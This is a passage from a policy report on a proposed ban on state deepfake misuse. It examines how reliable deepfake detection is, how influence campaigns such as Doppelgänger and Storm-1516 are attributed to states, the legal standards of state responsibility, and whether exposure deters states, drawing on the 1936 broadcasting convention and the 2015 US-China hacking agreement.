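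A better detector would not solve the problem, because it could only show whether a clip is synthetic. Whether the clip violates a ban on state misuse also depends on who released it, whom it shows and whether it has a label. Suppose the detector never makes a mistake and 200,000 of the other clips are lawful AI videos, such as advertisements, satire, dubbed speeches and films. It would flag 201,000 clips, of which 1,000, or about 0.5 per cent, would violate the ban. The figure of 200,000 may be low, since Hany Farid, a leading forensic expert, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*.

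Investigators therefore have to limit the search before they use a detector. Under the narrow wording proposed in the last section, they could begin with recordings of foreign office-holders and candidates, set aside those with a plain label, and ask the people shown whether the rest are genuine. That might leave a few dozen clips.

Detectors are much more useful at that stage. If a clip has an even chance of being fake, a flag from a detector that catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine clips raises that chance to 95 per cent. But the best result in von Stryk and Keuper's test was a detector that caught 13.5 per cent of fakes at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. A flag from that detector would raise the chance from 50 to only 73 per cent. No flag would lower it only to 48 per cent, so a clean result would be almost no evidence that the clip was genuine.

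Combining several forensic results helps only if they are independent. Three laboratories that run the same software will make the same mistakes, and processing a file once can both defeat a detector and erase a watermark. Evidence from outside the file is often better. For example, a candidate's diary may show that the meeting with a donor shown in a recording never took place, or somebody may find the genuine footage that the forger altered.

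Forensics can often show that a clip is synthetic and sometimes which tool made it. It cannot show who used the tool or on whose orders. The tool provider's account records may identify a customer, but the user could be a contractor, a private enthusiast or someone using a stolen account.

### Real footage dismissed as fake

Good fakes also make it easier to deny real recordings. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Cakiroglu and colleagues give an example from 2025, when White House staff confirmed that a video was genuine and the president then said that AI had made it.

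The public may be becoming more willing to believe such denials. Müller and Choong ran an online game in which people listened to a recording and guessed whether it was real, and compared the results with those of a similar game in 2021. The newer game's 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments. Their accuracy on fake speech was 71.2 per cent, little changed from 72.9 in 2021, but they recognised only 64.1 per cent of the real recordings, down from 72.7. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech. Some of the drop may have other causes, since the players were volunteers and the newer game included real recordings from more recent collections.

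For a ban, the liar's dividend matters most when the evidence against a state is a recording. Suppose a defector leaks a genuine recording of an officer ordering the port video, and the neighbouring government says the recording is AI-generated. The government can support this claim without forging anything. If ten detectors each independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a real recording, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one flagged this one. The government could then publish only the results that support its claim. Governments could prevent this by agreeing beforehand which detectors and thresholds count, and by requiring laboratories to publish every result.

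Signed records help more in defending genuine recordings than in exposing fakes. A forger will not sign a fake truthfully, but an honest person can use a camera that signs each recording as it is made, then point to the signature if somebody calls the footage false. A defector with an ordinary phone would not have that protection. ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI* (2024), a workshop report from the UN's telecommunications agency, concluded that such credentials would work only if they were available on all devices and platforms.

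Rival governments would also have to trust the same signatures. A standards project led by the ITU and two other international bodies has made a start on this. Participants include the C2PA coalition and a research institute run by China's industry ministry, according to Biometric Update's *UN initiative unites standards bodies to tackle global deepfake threat*. The project's first papers, in 2025, mapped the existing standards and set out options for regulators.

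Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights group Witness, told the ITU workshop that analysts also need substantial time to establish whether a recording is real and must then explain the result to the public. Falsely claiming that a genuine recording is fake four days before an election may therefore be as effective as releasing a fake video.

### What would settle the question

Existing tests do not show how well a treaty laboratory would perform. Most measure published software without human experts, and some may reward the wrong skill. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) checks for the second problem by adding a very simple classifier to a general-purpose model not trained to detect fakes, then seeing how much of a test it can solve. If it does well, the real and fake files probably differ in some irrelevant way, such as how they were compressed.

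A better test would give the same files to laboratories in countries that distrust one another. An independent organiser would make fakes with current generators, including some that the laboratories had never seen, and mix them with real recordings of similar people in similar settings. Before the laboratories received the files, the organiser would send them all through ordinary social media and messaging apps. Some files would carry forged marks. The laboratories would have four days, could use any method, and could answer "don't know". They would also have to name the model that made each fake, even though it might not be on their list.

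The organiser would need many real recordings, because a wrong accusation is the worst mistake a laboratory could make. If a laboratory flagged none of 3,000 real clips as fake, the organiser could be about 95 per cent confident that its false alarm rate was below one in 1,000. With only 30 real clips, as in Lin and colleagues' video test, a perfect result would show only that the rate was probably below one in ten. The organiser would have to repeat the test at least once a year, since a detector that does well on this year's generators may fail on next year's.

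If the laboratories agreed on nearly every file and made almost no false accusations, states could reasonably accept their finding that a clip was fake, even when it embarrassed an ally. If they mostly answered "don't know", a complaint would have to rest on evidence from outside the file. The most troubling result would be if laboratories disagreed about the same files depending on whose politician was shown, because better software would not fix that.

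## Can a campaign be traced to a state?

Even if every laboratory agrees that the port video is fake, the neighbouring government can agree and say that somebody else made it. To refute that, investigators have to connect the video to the accounts that released it, the accounts to the people who ran them, and those people to the government. Investigators have done this for some Russian campaigns. But most of the evidence that outsiders can collect connects one part of a campaign to another, and the connection to a government has usually depended on leaked or seized documents.

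### How investigators build a case

The methods for tracing a campaign to a state come from cyber security, where a hacker's tools often reveal who the hacker is. Propaganda is harder to trace because anyone can repeat a slogan. Pamment and Smith (2022) therefore proposed a separate framework in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, which they wrote for two research centres, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga and a similar one in Helsinki.

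Three kinds of evidence can help trace a campaign to a state. Technical evidence includes website registrations, network addresses and payments. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, for instance whether many accounts post the same text within a minute. Contextual evidence covers what a campaign claims, when it appears and who benefits. All three can come from public sources, a company's private records or intelligence services, but outside researchers mostly see only what is public. Before publishing, investigators also weigh legal and ethical questions, such as whether an accusation would expose a secret source.

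In *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) worked with a Ukrainian government centre to test the framework on campaigns about Ukraine. Some of the technical evidence was strong. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, their material reappeared at new web addresses. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, counted a site as part of the network only if it matched known sites on at least two technical points. Some of the new sites used RT's own name servers, the machines that direct browsers to a site, which an outsider could hardly have arranged.

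Other technical evidence was weak. One website had spread a false story that Ukraine was deporting children to Spain. The analysts noted that it used a Russian registrar, hid its owner's name, shared a network address with about 1,700 other sites and renewed a free security certificate every 90 days. They acknowledge that harmless sites often have these features, but argue that the combination is significant. It may not be, because the features tend to occur together on any cheaply run Russian site. Earlier reporting that tied the foundation behind the site to Yevgeny Prigozhin was better evidence.

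The timing of publication can be more revealing. Seventeen Kremlin-linked outlets ran a false story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other. Some cited the Telegram channel of a propagandist, Andrey Marochko, but the state news agency TASS had published the story before he did. Marochko was therefore not the original source, and somebody had probably distributed the story centrally.

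### A test from start to finish

In the fullest test, analysts collected more than 130,000 messages about corruption in Ukraine from the second half of 2023 and found 86 clusters that looked like coordinated campaigns. Telegram channels reposted the same material within one to three minutes of one another, and some imitated local Ukrainian media. Eleven accounts left 19 nearly identical comments under Ukrainian news pages, using templates from a channel called Digital Army of Russia. Smith and colleagues concluded, with at least 80 per cent confidence, that Russia's involvement was "state-shaped to state-coordinated".

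The conclusion is plausible, but the test is partly circular. The analysts selected the incidents partly because the stories matched Kremlin propaganda, then counted that match as contextual evidence of Russian involvement. They also had no payment records or contracts, which they say are often the evidence of state coordination.

A treaty should define its confidence levels in numbers, because two governments could both report "high" confidence and mean different things. Smith and colleagues call their confidence of 80 per cent or more "high", but on a Microsoft scale that they reproduce, "high" begins at 60 per cent and 80 per cent or more is "very high".

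### What the law requires

The legal test for attributing a campaign to a state is narrower than the one analysts use. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001, and courts treat most of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for what its agencies and officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their orders. It is responsible for the acts of private people only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

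In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for paying, training and arming the contra rebels. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' own abuses, because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test, "overall control" of an armed group. In 2007 the International Court declined to adopt that test for state responsibility.

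Smith and colleagues grade state involvement on a scale by the cyber security scholar Jason Healey. The table compares the scale's main degrees with the legal test. The last column is a rough interpretation, since courts have rarely had to apply the test to influence campaigns.

| Degree | What the government does | Is it legally responsible for the campaign? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Knows about the campaign and takes no action | Not for the campaign itself |
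| Encouraged | Endorses it as a matter of policy | Probably not |
| Shaped | Gives some support to outsiders who control it | Probably not |
| Coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and helps them, often secretly | Only with proof of instructions or control |
| Ordered | Has outsiders run it on the government's behalf | Yes |
| Rogue-conducted | Officials run it without approval | Yes, if they act in their official role |
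| Executed or integrated | Controls it directly with state staff and resources | Yes |

The finding on the corruption campaign would probably fail the legal test, although a diplomat might consider it enough for a protest. A deepfake treaty could set a different rule. The narrow wording proposed earlier forbids a party to "pay or direct others" to release a fake, so a contract and a bank transfer would be enough to show a breach, without proof that officials controlled each video.

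Governments have not agreed on how strong the proof must be. The International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for the charge of genocide in 2007 but seems to have accepted less in ordinary disputes. The OPCW's investigators in Syria used a standard of "reasonable grounds". A state that accuses another of running a deepfake campaign can choose whichever standard its evidence meets.

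A case about mines in Albanian waters suggests how a court might treat a state that cannot collect the evidence it needs. The mines killed more than 40 British sailors in 1946. Britain alleged that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's help, but the International Court of Justice found the evidence for this insufficient. However, because Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory, the judges let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. They concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and was responsible for failing to warn ships.

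A treaty could also require governments to stop campaigns that they know others are running from their territory. It is often easier to prove that a government knew about a campaign than that it ordered one, especially after a formal complaint. But this duty would give governments an excuse to police what their citizens write, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a state can reliably stop these campaigns without restricting free expression.

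### Doppelgänger in October 2026

Doppelgänger is a Russian operation that copies the websites of real newspapers and fills the copies with invented articles. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by Alethea, an American company that investigates online threats, describes a new wave that began on 7 October. The wave targeted the US midterms, Israel's election on 27 October and the 2027 French presidential race.

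More than 50 accounts on X posed as Israelis or French voters and posted in three synchronised bursts. Over a thousand other accounts spread the posts, about 150,000 times by Alethea's estimate. The posts linked to copies of the Israeli site Walla! News and the French newspapers *Le Parisien* and *Le Point*. One theme was that Democrats had turned against Israel, and another was that President Macron was sacrificing French living standards to pay for Ukraine's defence. Few real people responded.

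Alethea has "high confidence" that this was Doppelgänger, because four layers of the campaign matched earlier ones.

The amplifying accounts quoted the original posts without adding text, and placed the quotes in replies under popular posts about politics, sport or celebrities. Monitoring tools that search for keywords miss these replies. Alethea, which calls the technique Invisible Ink, had documented it in Doppelgänger's activity in 2024. All the mass-produced accounts that Alethea sampled were created within the same eight and a half hours on 5 October, probably by a single operator or seller.

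The links also followed a kind of route that researchers have repeatedly reported in Doppelgänger campaigns. A reader who clicked passed through a throwaway address, then a cloaking page, which can show different visitors different things, and then a server that forwarded them to the fake article. Sixteen throwaway addresses led to the same cloaking page and server.

Doppelgänger had copied all three news outlets before. For Walla! and *Le Point*, the operators reused each outlet's name and changed only the ending of the web address.

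The fourth match was in the registration records. The addresses of the two French copies were registered seven seconds apart on 12 May 2025, and the Israeli one 90 minutes later. If two strangers had chosen the same day, the chance of their registering within seven seconds of each other would have been about one in 6,000. The timing is therefore very strong evidence that the French copies have a common origin, but not that whoever registered them was Russian.

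The strength of the combined evidence depends on whether the layers are independent. Suppose that Doppelgänger's usual operators and an imitator are equally likely at first to have run the campaign, and that each layer is four times as likely to appear if it was the usual operators. Four independent layers would favour the usual operators by 256 to one, which is near certainty. But an imitator who copied the whole method would reproduce every layer at once, and the odds might then be nearer four to one, a probability of 80 per cent.

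Imitation is possible because researchers have published much of the method and, as Alethea notes, commercial vendors sell parts of it, including bulk accounts, cloaking and cloned sites. An imitator would still need a reason to attack Macron, Turkey and the Democrats in the same operation, and the most obvious beneficiary is Russia. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, had also seen Doppelgänger start addressing Hebrew speakers in 2025 (EEAS, 2026). Alethea is probably right, but the layers alone identify only a method and, at best, a group of operators.

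### Where the link to the Kremlin comes from

The evidence linking the operation to the Russian state is older. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web addresses that the operation used. It said two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, ran the operation at the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. Its court filing quoted notes from meetings between the contractors and officials. Around the same time, journalists obtained a large set of the Social Design Agency's documents. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency later analysed the leaked documents. According to Alethea, they show that France and Israel were standing targets.

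The documents are much better evidence than matching web addresses because they concern who gave the orders. This makes Doppelgänger the model case for attribution without inspectors. But the documents are from 2024 or earlier, and the new posts are from October 2026. Alethea's four layers suggest that the same operators are still at work, but cannot show who was paying those operators in 2026 or whether an official approved this wave. That gap need not prevent a political accusation, but it is the first thing a lawyer for the Russian government would raise.

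The port video would be far harder to trace. The agency in the invented case had no known earlier campaigns, so investigators would have nothing to match the new accounts against. Pattern-matching catches operators who reuse their methods, but a state that wanted to interfere in only one election could use new ones.

### The deepfakes of the 2026 midterms

Two other Russian campaigns used deepfakes against Democratic candidates before the US elections of 3 November 2026. They differed in how they reached people.

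The Matryoshka network, which the EEAS calls Operation Overload, released AI-made videos of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urging people not to vote for Democrats. Some carried the logos of real news organisations. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian accounts, warned about them in early September, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some of the videos promoted a campaign called #AllDemocratsAreCriminals.

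The audience was largely fictitious. Bloomberg found that clips gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then none, with almost no likes or reposts. A treaty that covered only fakes with a large audience would have to allow for operators buying views, perhaps to impress their superiors.

Storm-1516 reached more real people. On 20 October, a new account with few followers posted two videos that baselessly accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), fifteen suspected bots shared the post at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings published one of the videos themselves. One of the three had previously advertised for paid partnerships. Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views for one video within 24 hours. X suspended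 the first account and one of the large ones by late the next day.

Researchers at Clemson University, Alethea and the analysis company Graphika all blamed Storm-1516. Their evidence was mostly behavioural. The network typically films real actors and swaps their faces with AI, and the large accounts had spread its stories before. Darren Linvill of Clemson found the same overlap among accounts sharing another video, which used the name and photograph of a former intern, Haya Akbik, to smear Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio (MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026)). Akbik said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up".

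Sources disagree about who runs Storm-1516. Meduza reports a link to Russian military intelligence. The BBC's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* reports that Clemson researchers have connected the network to veterans of Prigozhin's "troll factory". Both may be right, since the veterans could now be working for military intelligence. France officially condemned the operation in May 2025, according to Odessa Journal, but the EEAS still listed it as "non-attributed" and "Russia-aligned" in March 2026. Official sources can therefore differ on whether to attribute the same network to the Russian state.

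| | Doppelgänger | Matryoshka | Storm-1516 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Posts linking to copied news sites | Fake celebrity videos and news reports | Staged accusations against candidates |
| Main way of spreading | Quotes hidden in replies | Bots and inflated view counts | Influencers, some of them paid |
| Public evidence about who runs it | Seized and leaked documents name two companies | Mostly its behaviour and its alignment with Russia | Shared accounts, with conflicting accounts of the operator |

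The narrow wording proposed earlier protects only office-holders and candidates, so it would miss several of these videos and the Bolivian recording. The Talarico video that the Associated Press describes showed a supposed former student making an accusation, and the celebrities were not running for office. Extending the rule to any real person would cover the celebrities and probably the former intern, but not an accuser the forgers had invented. Verifiers would also have to check many more complaints.

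### An assessment that two lawmakers made public

American intelligence agencies had reached a conclusion about Russia too, but the public heard it from two lawmakers. The agencies sent Congress a classified assessment in October, and on 21 October Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, described it to reporters. They said that Russia was trying to harm Democrats. NPR adds that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports that China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence efforts. The lawmakers stressed that no country was trying to tamper with the votes.

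Himes and Warner may have summarised the assessment accurately, but voters heard about an attack on Democrats from two Democrats, without seeing the evidence. Republican voters had little reason to accept the claim, and foreign governments had even less.

Without an agreed standard for attribution, a government can use it to discredit an election as well as to protect one. Before the vote, Democrats on the intelligence committees had rehearsed what to do if President Trump alleged foreign interference, according to CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026). They feared that he would not accept the results.

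Federal agencies used to say publicly who was behind a campaign. In October 2024 the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the cyber security agency CISA blamed Russia for a fake video of ballots being torn up, a day after it spread. During 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's foreign influence task force, closed the State Department office that dealt with foreign information manipulation, and cut back related work at CISA and under the intelligence director. CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the videos of October 2026. Congress has fared somewhat better. Warner and Himes described improved access under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, according to *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

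### What the EU's figures count

The EEAS publishes the most detailed official count of such campaigns. It detected 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29 per cent to Russia and 6 per cent to China. Although the service is well staffed and specialises in this work, it could not attribute the other 65 per cent, about 350 incidents, to any state.

Russia's 29 per cent is a share of all 540 incidents. China Observers' *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge* wrongly describes it as a share of "attributable" incidents. Russia's share of the attributed incidents alone would be about 83 per cent.

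The EEAS found that AI featured in 147 incidents, or 27 per cent of the total, up from 41 the year before. Part of the increase may reflect closer attention to AI, or material in which AI is easier to recognise. The EEAS also found that much of the AI material was low quality and attracted little genuine interest.

The count is not a representative sample of the world's influence campaigns. The EEAS says it does not monitor every region or language and that its data are selective. About 88 per cent of the posts and other items it recorded were on X, partly because X's data are easier to get than other large platforms' data. More importantly, the EEAS found that the unattributed incidents also showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks, so in effect every incident in the count has some connection to Russia or China. The figures therefore cannot show how much those two countries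 do compared with Israel, Iran, the United States or anybody else.

### Who investigates, and whom they leave out

Independent investigators provide less separate confirmation of who ran a campaign than their number suggests. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. Nineteen made their own attribution, 26 repeated somebody else's, ten added evidence to an existing one, and four made none. Three American groups, Graphika, the Atlantic Council and the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote half of the reports. Platforms often told such groups in advance that they planned to remove accounts, so that the groups could publish at the same time. Several reports that name the same culprit may therefore rest on one company's judgment.

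Russia was accused in 49 per cent of the reports and Iran in 12 per cent. Russia may well be the most active country, but investigators' funders, languages and data also affect which countries they examine. Pamment and Smith point out that a company may avoid naming a government that could shut it out of a market or retaliate with new rules. However, independent groups sometimes accuse Western partners. The Citizen Lab, at a university in Canada, found that an Israeli agency was probably behind the Evin Prison video.

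The field has also lost some of its best tools and people. Stanford wound down its Internet Observatory in 2024, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, which let researchers see what was spreading on Facebook. Smith and colleagues report that further limits on access to platform data in 2024 and 2025 have made public investigations harder. A treaty that relied on research groups would need to fund some of them, preferably in several countries.

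### False trails and planted evidence

Most of the accounts amplifying Doppelgänger's posts in October carried labels on X that pointed to Turkey. Alethea dismissed the labels because they show only where an account connects from, which an operator can disguise. The campaign also attacked Turkey, which made Turkish sponsorship very unlikely. This reasoning is sensible, although a forger who anticipated it could attack its own country to look innocent.

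Evidence can mislead investigators even when no one intends it to. The EEAS found one network of bots on X promoting material from both Overload, a Russia-aligned operation, and Spamouflage, a China-aligned one. It suspects that the bots are for hire and that each customer supplies a list of posts to promote. Tracing such accounts would lead investigators to the supplier, which may have several governments as customers.

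Hackers have planted false evidence about who carried out an attack. The malware that disrupted computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. Security researchers discovered that these traces were forged, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Forgers can also produce evidence for public investigators to find. During the 2025 Polish and German elections, anonymous Telegram channels circulated fabricated documents accusing Ukraine of interference, according to the EEAS. In an earlier campaign that Smith and colleagues describe, forged billboards and a forged military order suggested that Poland was about to invade western Ukraine. A fake BBC video then presented both as proof, so each forgery seemed to confirm the others.

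The problem is familiar from disputes over chemical and biological weapons. The Trench's *Evidence Poisoning* recalls that such allegations have typically led to information warfare, with one side calling the evidence fake and the other defending it. AI makes it easier to forge an entire archive of plausible emails, invoices and photographs, rather than a single letter.

Smith and colleagues recommend that investigators rely on independent indicators from at least two kinds of evidence, state their confidence as a range and list what they do not know. This guards well against coincidence and honest mistakes, but less well against a forger, who can plant a website registration and a matching "leaked" contract. Investigators would be safer if they preserved files with a reliable timestamp before anyone made an accusation. They could also look for records that no forger controls, such as a bank's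 own copy of a payment.

The evidence against the Social Design Agency is comparatively well corroborated, because an American court filing and a leak to journalists describe the same company doing the same work. They would corroborate each other fully only if they came from separate sources, and the public cannot check whether they did.

### What would settle the question

The best evidence in a single case would be an instruction or payment from the state, confirmed by someone outside the dispute. For the port video, that could be a contract with the people who ran the false accounts, together with the platform's login records and a bank statement. An insider could supply the contract, as defectors supplied evidence of the Soviet germ programme. With none of this evidence, investigators might persuade allies that the neighbour was probably responsible, but they could not rule out an imitator.

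Researchers could now test whether attribution methods work in general. The leaked Social Design Agency documents identify who was behind some campaigns. For each one, researchers could check whether outsiders had attributed it correctly, blamed someone else, or failed to notice it. The unnoticed campaigns matter most, because published reports leave them out.

A harder test would use campaigns with known authors. An independent organiser would hire several teams to run influence campaigns on a closed copy of a social network, with paid volunteers as the audience. Some teams would develop their own methods, while others would imitate Doppelgänger or plant evidence against a rival team. Investigators from countries that distrust one another would then name the author of each campaign and state their confidence as a percentage.

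The organiser would check whether investigators' stated confidence matched how often they were right. If they gave 80 per cent confidence to 50 attributions, about 40 should be right. If only 30 were, they would be badly overconfident, since bad luck alone would almost never produce so low a score. The organiser should also repeat the exercise with more evidence each time, starting with public posts, then adding the platform's private records and finally payment records. If investigators could tell an imitator from the original only after seeing the private records, a treaty should not let anyone declare a state in breach without them.

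## Does exposure change what states do?

Even if investigators trace the port video to the neighbouring agency and other governments believe them, the neighbour may make another video for the next election if it expects to gain more than it loses. *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a review for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, describes deterrence as making the expected losses from an action outweigh the expected gains. FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference, the EU's term for influence campaigns and similar conduct.

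### The deterrence sum

Exposure costs a government something only if people notice its campaign, investigators trace it, and other governments believe them. It therefore deters a government only if

s × t × b × C > G

Here s is the chance that people notice a campaign, t is the chance that investigators trace a noticed campaign, and b is the chance that other governments accept the finding. C is the loss the state then suffers from exposure, and G is the state's expected gain from the campaign after its expenses. Coe and Vaynman's condition is similar, but their penalty is the loss of a reward.

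Suppose that people notice 95 per cent of campaigns, investigators trace 40 per cent of those, and other governments believe the investigators half the time. If a state gains 10 from a campaign and loses 30 when exposed, its expected loss is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 30, or 5.7, so the campaign is still worth running. The table shows what happens when one of these values changes, and when the evidence is perfect but the loss from exposure is small.

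| Change | Expected cost, against a gain of 10 | Does exposure deter? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | No |
| People notice every campaign | 6.0 | No |
| Investigators trace twice as many | 11.4 | Yes |
| Other governments always believe them | 11.4 | Yes |
| Exposure costs 60 instead of 30 | 11.4 | Yes |
| All three chances are 100 per cent, but exposure costs only 8 | 8.0 | No |

Better detection of fakes hardly helps deter states, because people already notice most campaigns. Doubling the chance that a campaign is traced to the state, the chance that people believe the finding, or the harm that exposure does to the state would strengthen deterrence equally. But neither chance can rise above 100 per cent, and if exposure harms the state less than the campaign benefits it, even perfect evidence will not deter it. The harm from exposure therefore matters most.

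C includes only the losses that a state could avoid by behaving well. A government that is already under heavy sanctions for something else, or expects them whatever it does, loses little more when somebody exposes its deepfakes.

### The broadcasting convention of 1936

Radio propaganda is a useful comparison because its source was usually obvious. In the 1930s it was hard to hide a station strong enough to reach another country, and Grandin (1939), in *The Political Use of the Radio*, could classify political programmes by the nation that sent them. According to a British parliamentary answer in Hansard (1936), the broadcasters' international union already considered it "an inadmissible act" to keep aiming such programmes at another country after that country's broadcasters had protested.

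In September 1936 a League of Nations conference in Geneva adopted a treaty on broadcasting. Countries that joined had to stop broadcasts from their territory that incited people in other countries to disorder or war. They also had to stop statements likely to harm international understanding if the broadcasters knew, or should have known, that they were false. False statements had to be corrected quickly. Disputes could go to arbitration or to the international court, but the treaty set no penalty for violations.

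The governments most likely to break the rules did not accept them. *In Cause of Peace* (Evening Star, 1936) reports that the Italian delegation walked out the day before the signing, that Italy and Hungary did not sign, and that the Soviet Union signed with reservations. Germany and Japan never joined. The treaty took effect in April 1938, 17 months before war began in Europe, and there is no well-known case of it stopping a station from broadcasting.

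Italy's Radio Bari had been broadcasting attacks in Arabic on British rule in the Middle East for years. Britain started its own Arabic service in January 1938. That April, Italy promised to stop hostile propaganda as part of a wider bargain, in which Britain agreed to recognise the Italian conquest of Ethiopia once other conditions were met. Radio Bari's attacks on Britain then softened for a while. Everybody, including Britain, had known all along who ran the station, but Italy now had something to gain by stopping.

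Attribution was therefore not the main obstacle in 1936. The treaty shows that a ban can fail when the source is known, but it is a poor test of whether members keep such a promise, because it had so little time to work and the worst offenders stayed out.

Democracies that agree to a rule against false broadcasts risk having a censor use it against them, as the convention's later history shows. The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1983 while jamming Western radio stations. The Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain all withdrew between 1982 and 1985.

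### The 2015 agreement on trade secrets

The closest natural experiment for a ban without inspectors is a promise about hacking. The United States accepted that governments spy on each other for national security, but objected when China stole from American companies to help Chinese ones. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant publicly traced thefts from 141 companies to a unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers, and in April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions for serious hacking. According to *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison 2019), newspapers then reported that sanctions might come before President Xi's state visit that September, and a senior Chinese delegation came to Washington for four days of talks.

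On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. They also set up a hotline and regular talks. Two months later the G20 adopted almost the same wording, according to Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*. The rule depended on the purpose of the theft, since it forbade stealing a design for a company but not stealing the same design for the army. Nobody could inspect Chinese agencies, so Western intelligence services and security firms did the monitoring.

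The best public count of suspected Chinese intrusions came from FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Since early 2013 these groups had broken into 262 networks, 182 of them belonging to American organisations. FireEye counted more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). According to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), American security executives and government advisers concluded that China seemed to be keeping its promise.

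But the agreement cannot have started the fall, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. FireEye suggested several causes.

Exposure alone is the least convincing explanation for the decline. The number of intrusions stayed high for more than a year after Mandiant named the Chinese army unit. American pressure fits the dates better. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy* points out that the decline followed the indictments of May 2014 and steepened in July 2015, just after the administration finalised its power to impose sanctions.

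Xi's own reforms may instead explain the fall in intrusions. He was centralising control over hacking and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. FireEye saw intrusions fall in 25 other countries as well as the United States, which fits domestic reform better than a response to American threats. But Xi's main reorganisation of the army's hackers came at the end of 2015, after most of the fall had happened.

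The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye's data came largely from its customers and investigations, and one group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014. Another group seems to have stopped attacking American organisations and shifted to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan.

Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Some were after technology with both military and commercial uses, such as navigation software, and FireEye could not tell whether a theft was for the army or for a company without knowing where the data went. This made violations hard to prove, and CNAS (2018), an American think tank, found limited evidence of obvious ones.

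By 2018 China's compliance with the 2015 deal appeared to be weakening. In August a US intelligence official still described the volume of Chinese hacking as "significantly lower" than before the deal, but in September Segal (2018), in *China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property*, wrote that Beijing had adapted its methods. In December the United States charged two hackers who, it said, had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries. Deputy Attorney General Rosenstein said that this violated the 2015 commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain made the same accusation that day, according to SecurityWeek.

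A credible threat of sanctions, together with changes inside China, most likely reduced the hacking for two or three years, and the agreement may have prolonged the effect. Burke suggests that the agreement may have broken down because China never meant to comply for long, because Xi saw the deal as a personal promise to Obama, or because the undefined line between commercial and security hacking let Beijing justify what it wanted to do. By the end of 2018 China also had less to lose by continuing, because the United States had already imposed tariffs on it, partly over this kind of theft.

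The agreement at least gave Washington and London a specific promise to cite, but a public finding took more than three years and came from the accusers.

### Doppelgänger after the sanctions

China in 2015 wanted a successful state visit and good trade relations. Russia in 2026 seems to have much less to lose. Doppelgänger, the Russian operation that copies newspaper websites, came back even though the United States seized its web addresses and the US, EU and Britain sanctioned the companies behind it. According to Alethea, the operators kept their newest copies of news sites unused for 17 months, until the last weeks before the American and Israeli elections.

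Seizures do not seem to bother the operators much. Many of their copied sites were basic, perhaps because they expected to lose them. The sanctions also had gaps. Colley cites a 2026 finding by the research group EU DisinfoLab that the Social Design Agency, one of the sanctioned companies, could still use hosting in the Netherlands, advertising services in Ireland and other services in Estonia and Germany. Doppelgänger's return might therefore show that sanctions do not deter, or only that Europe did not enforce them.

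Exposure may even have helped the contractors. The Social Design Agency's leaked documents suggest it told its clients that Western coverage of its fakes was a sign of success. If officials in Moscow agreed, C in the deterrence sum was close to zero or negative, and better attribution would not have deterred them.

### Why the evidence is weak

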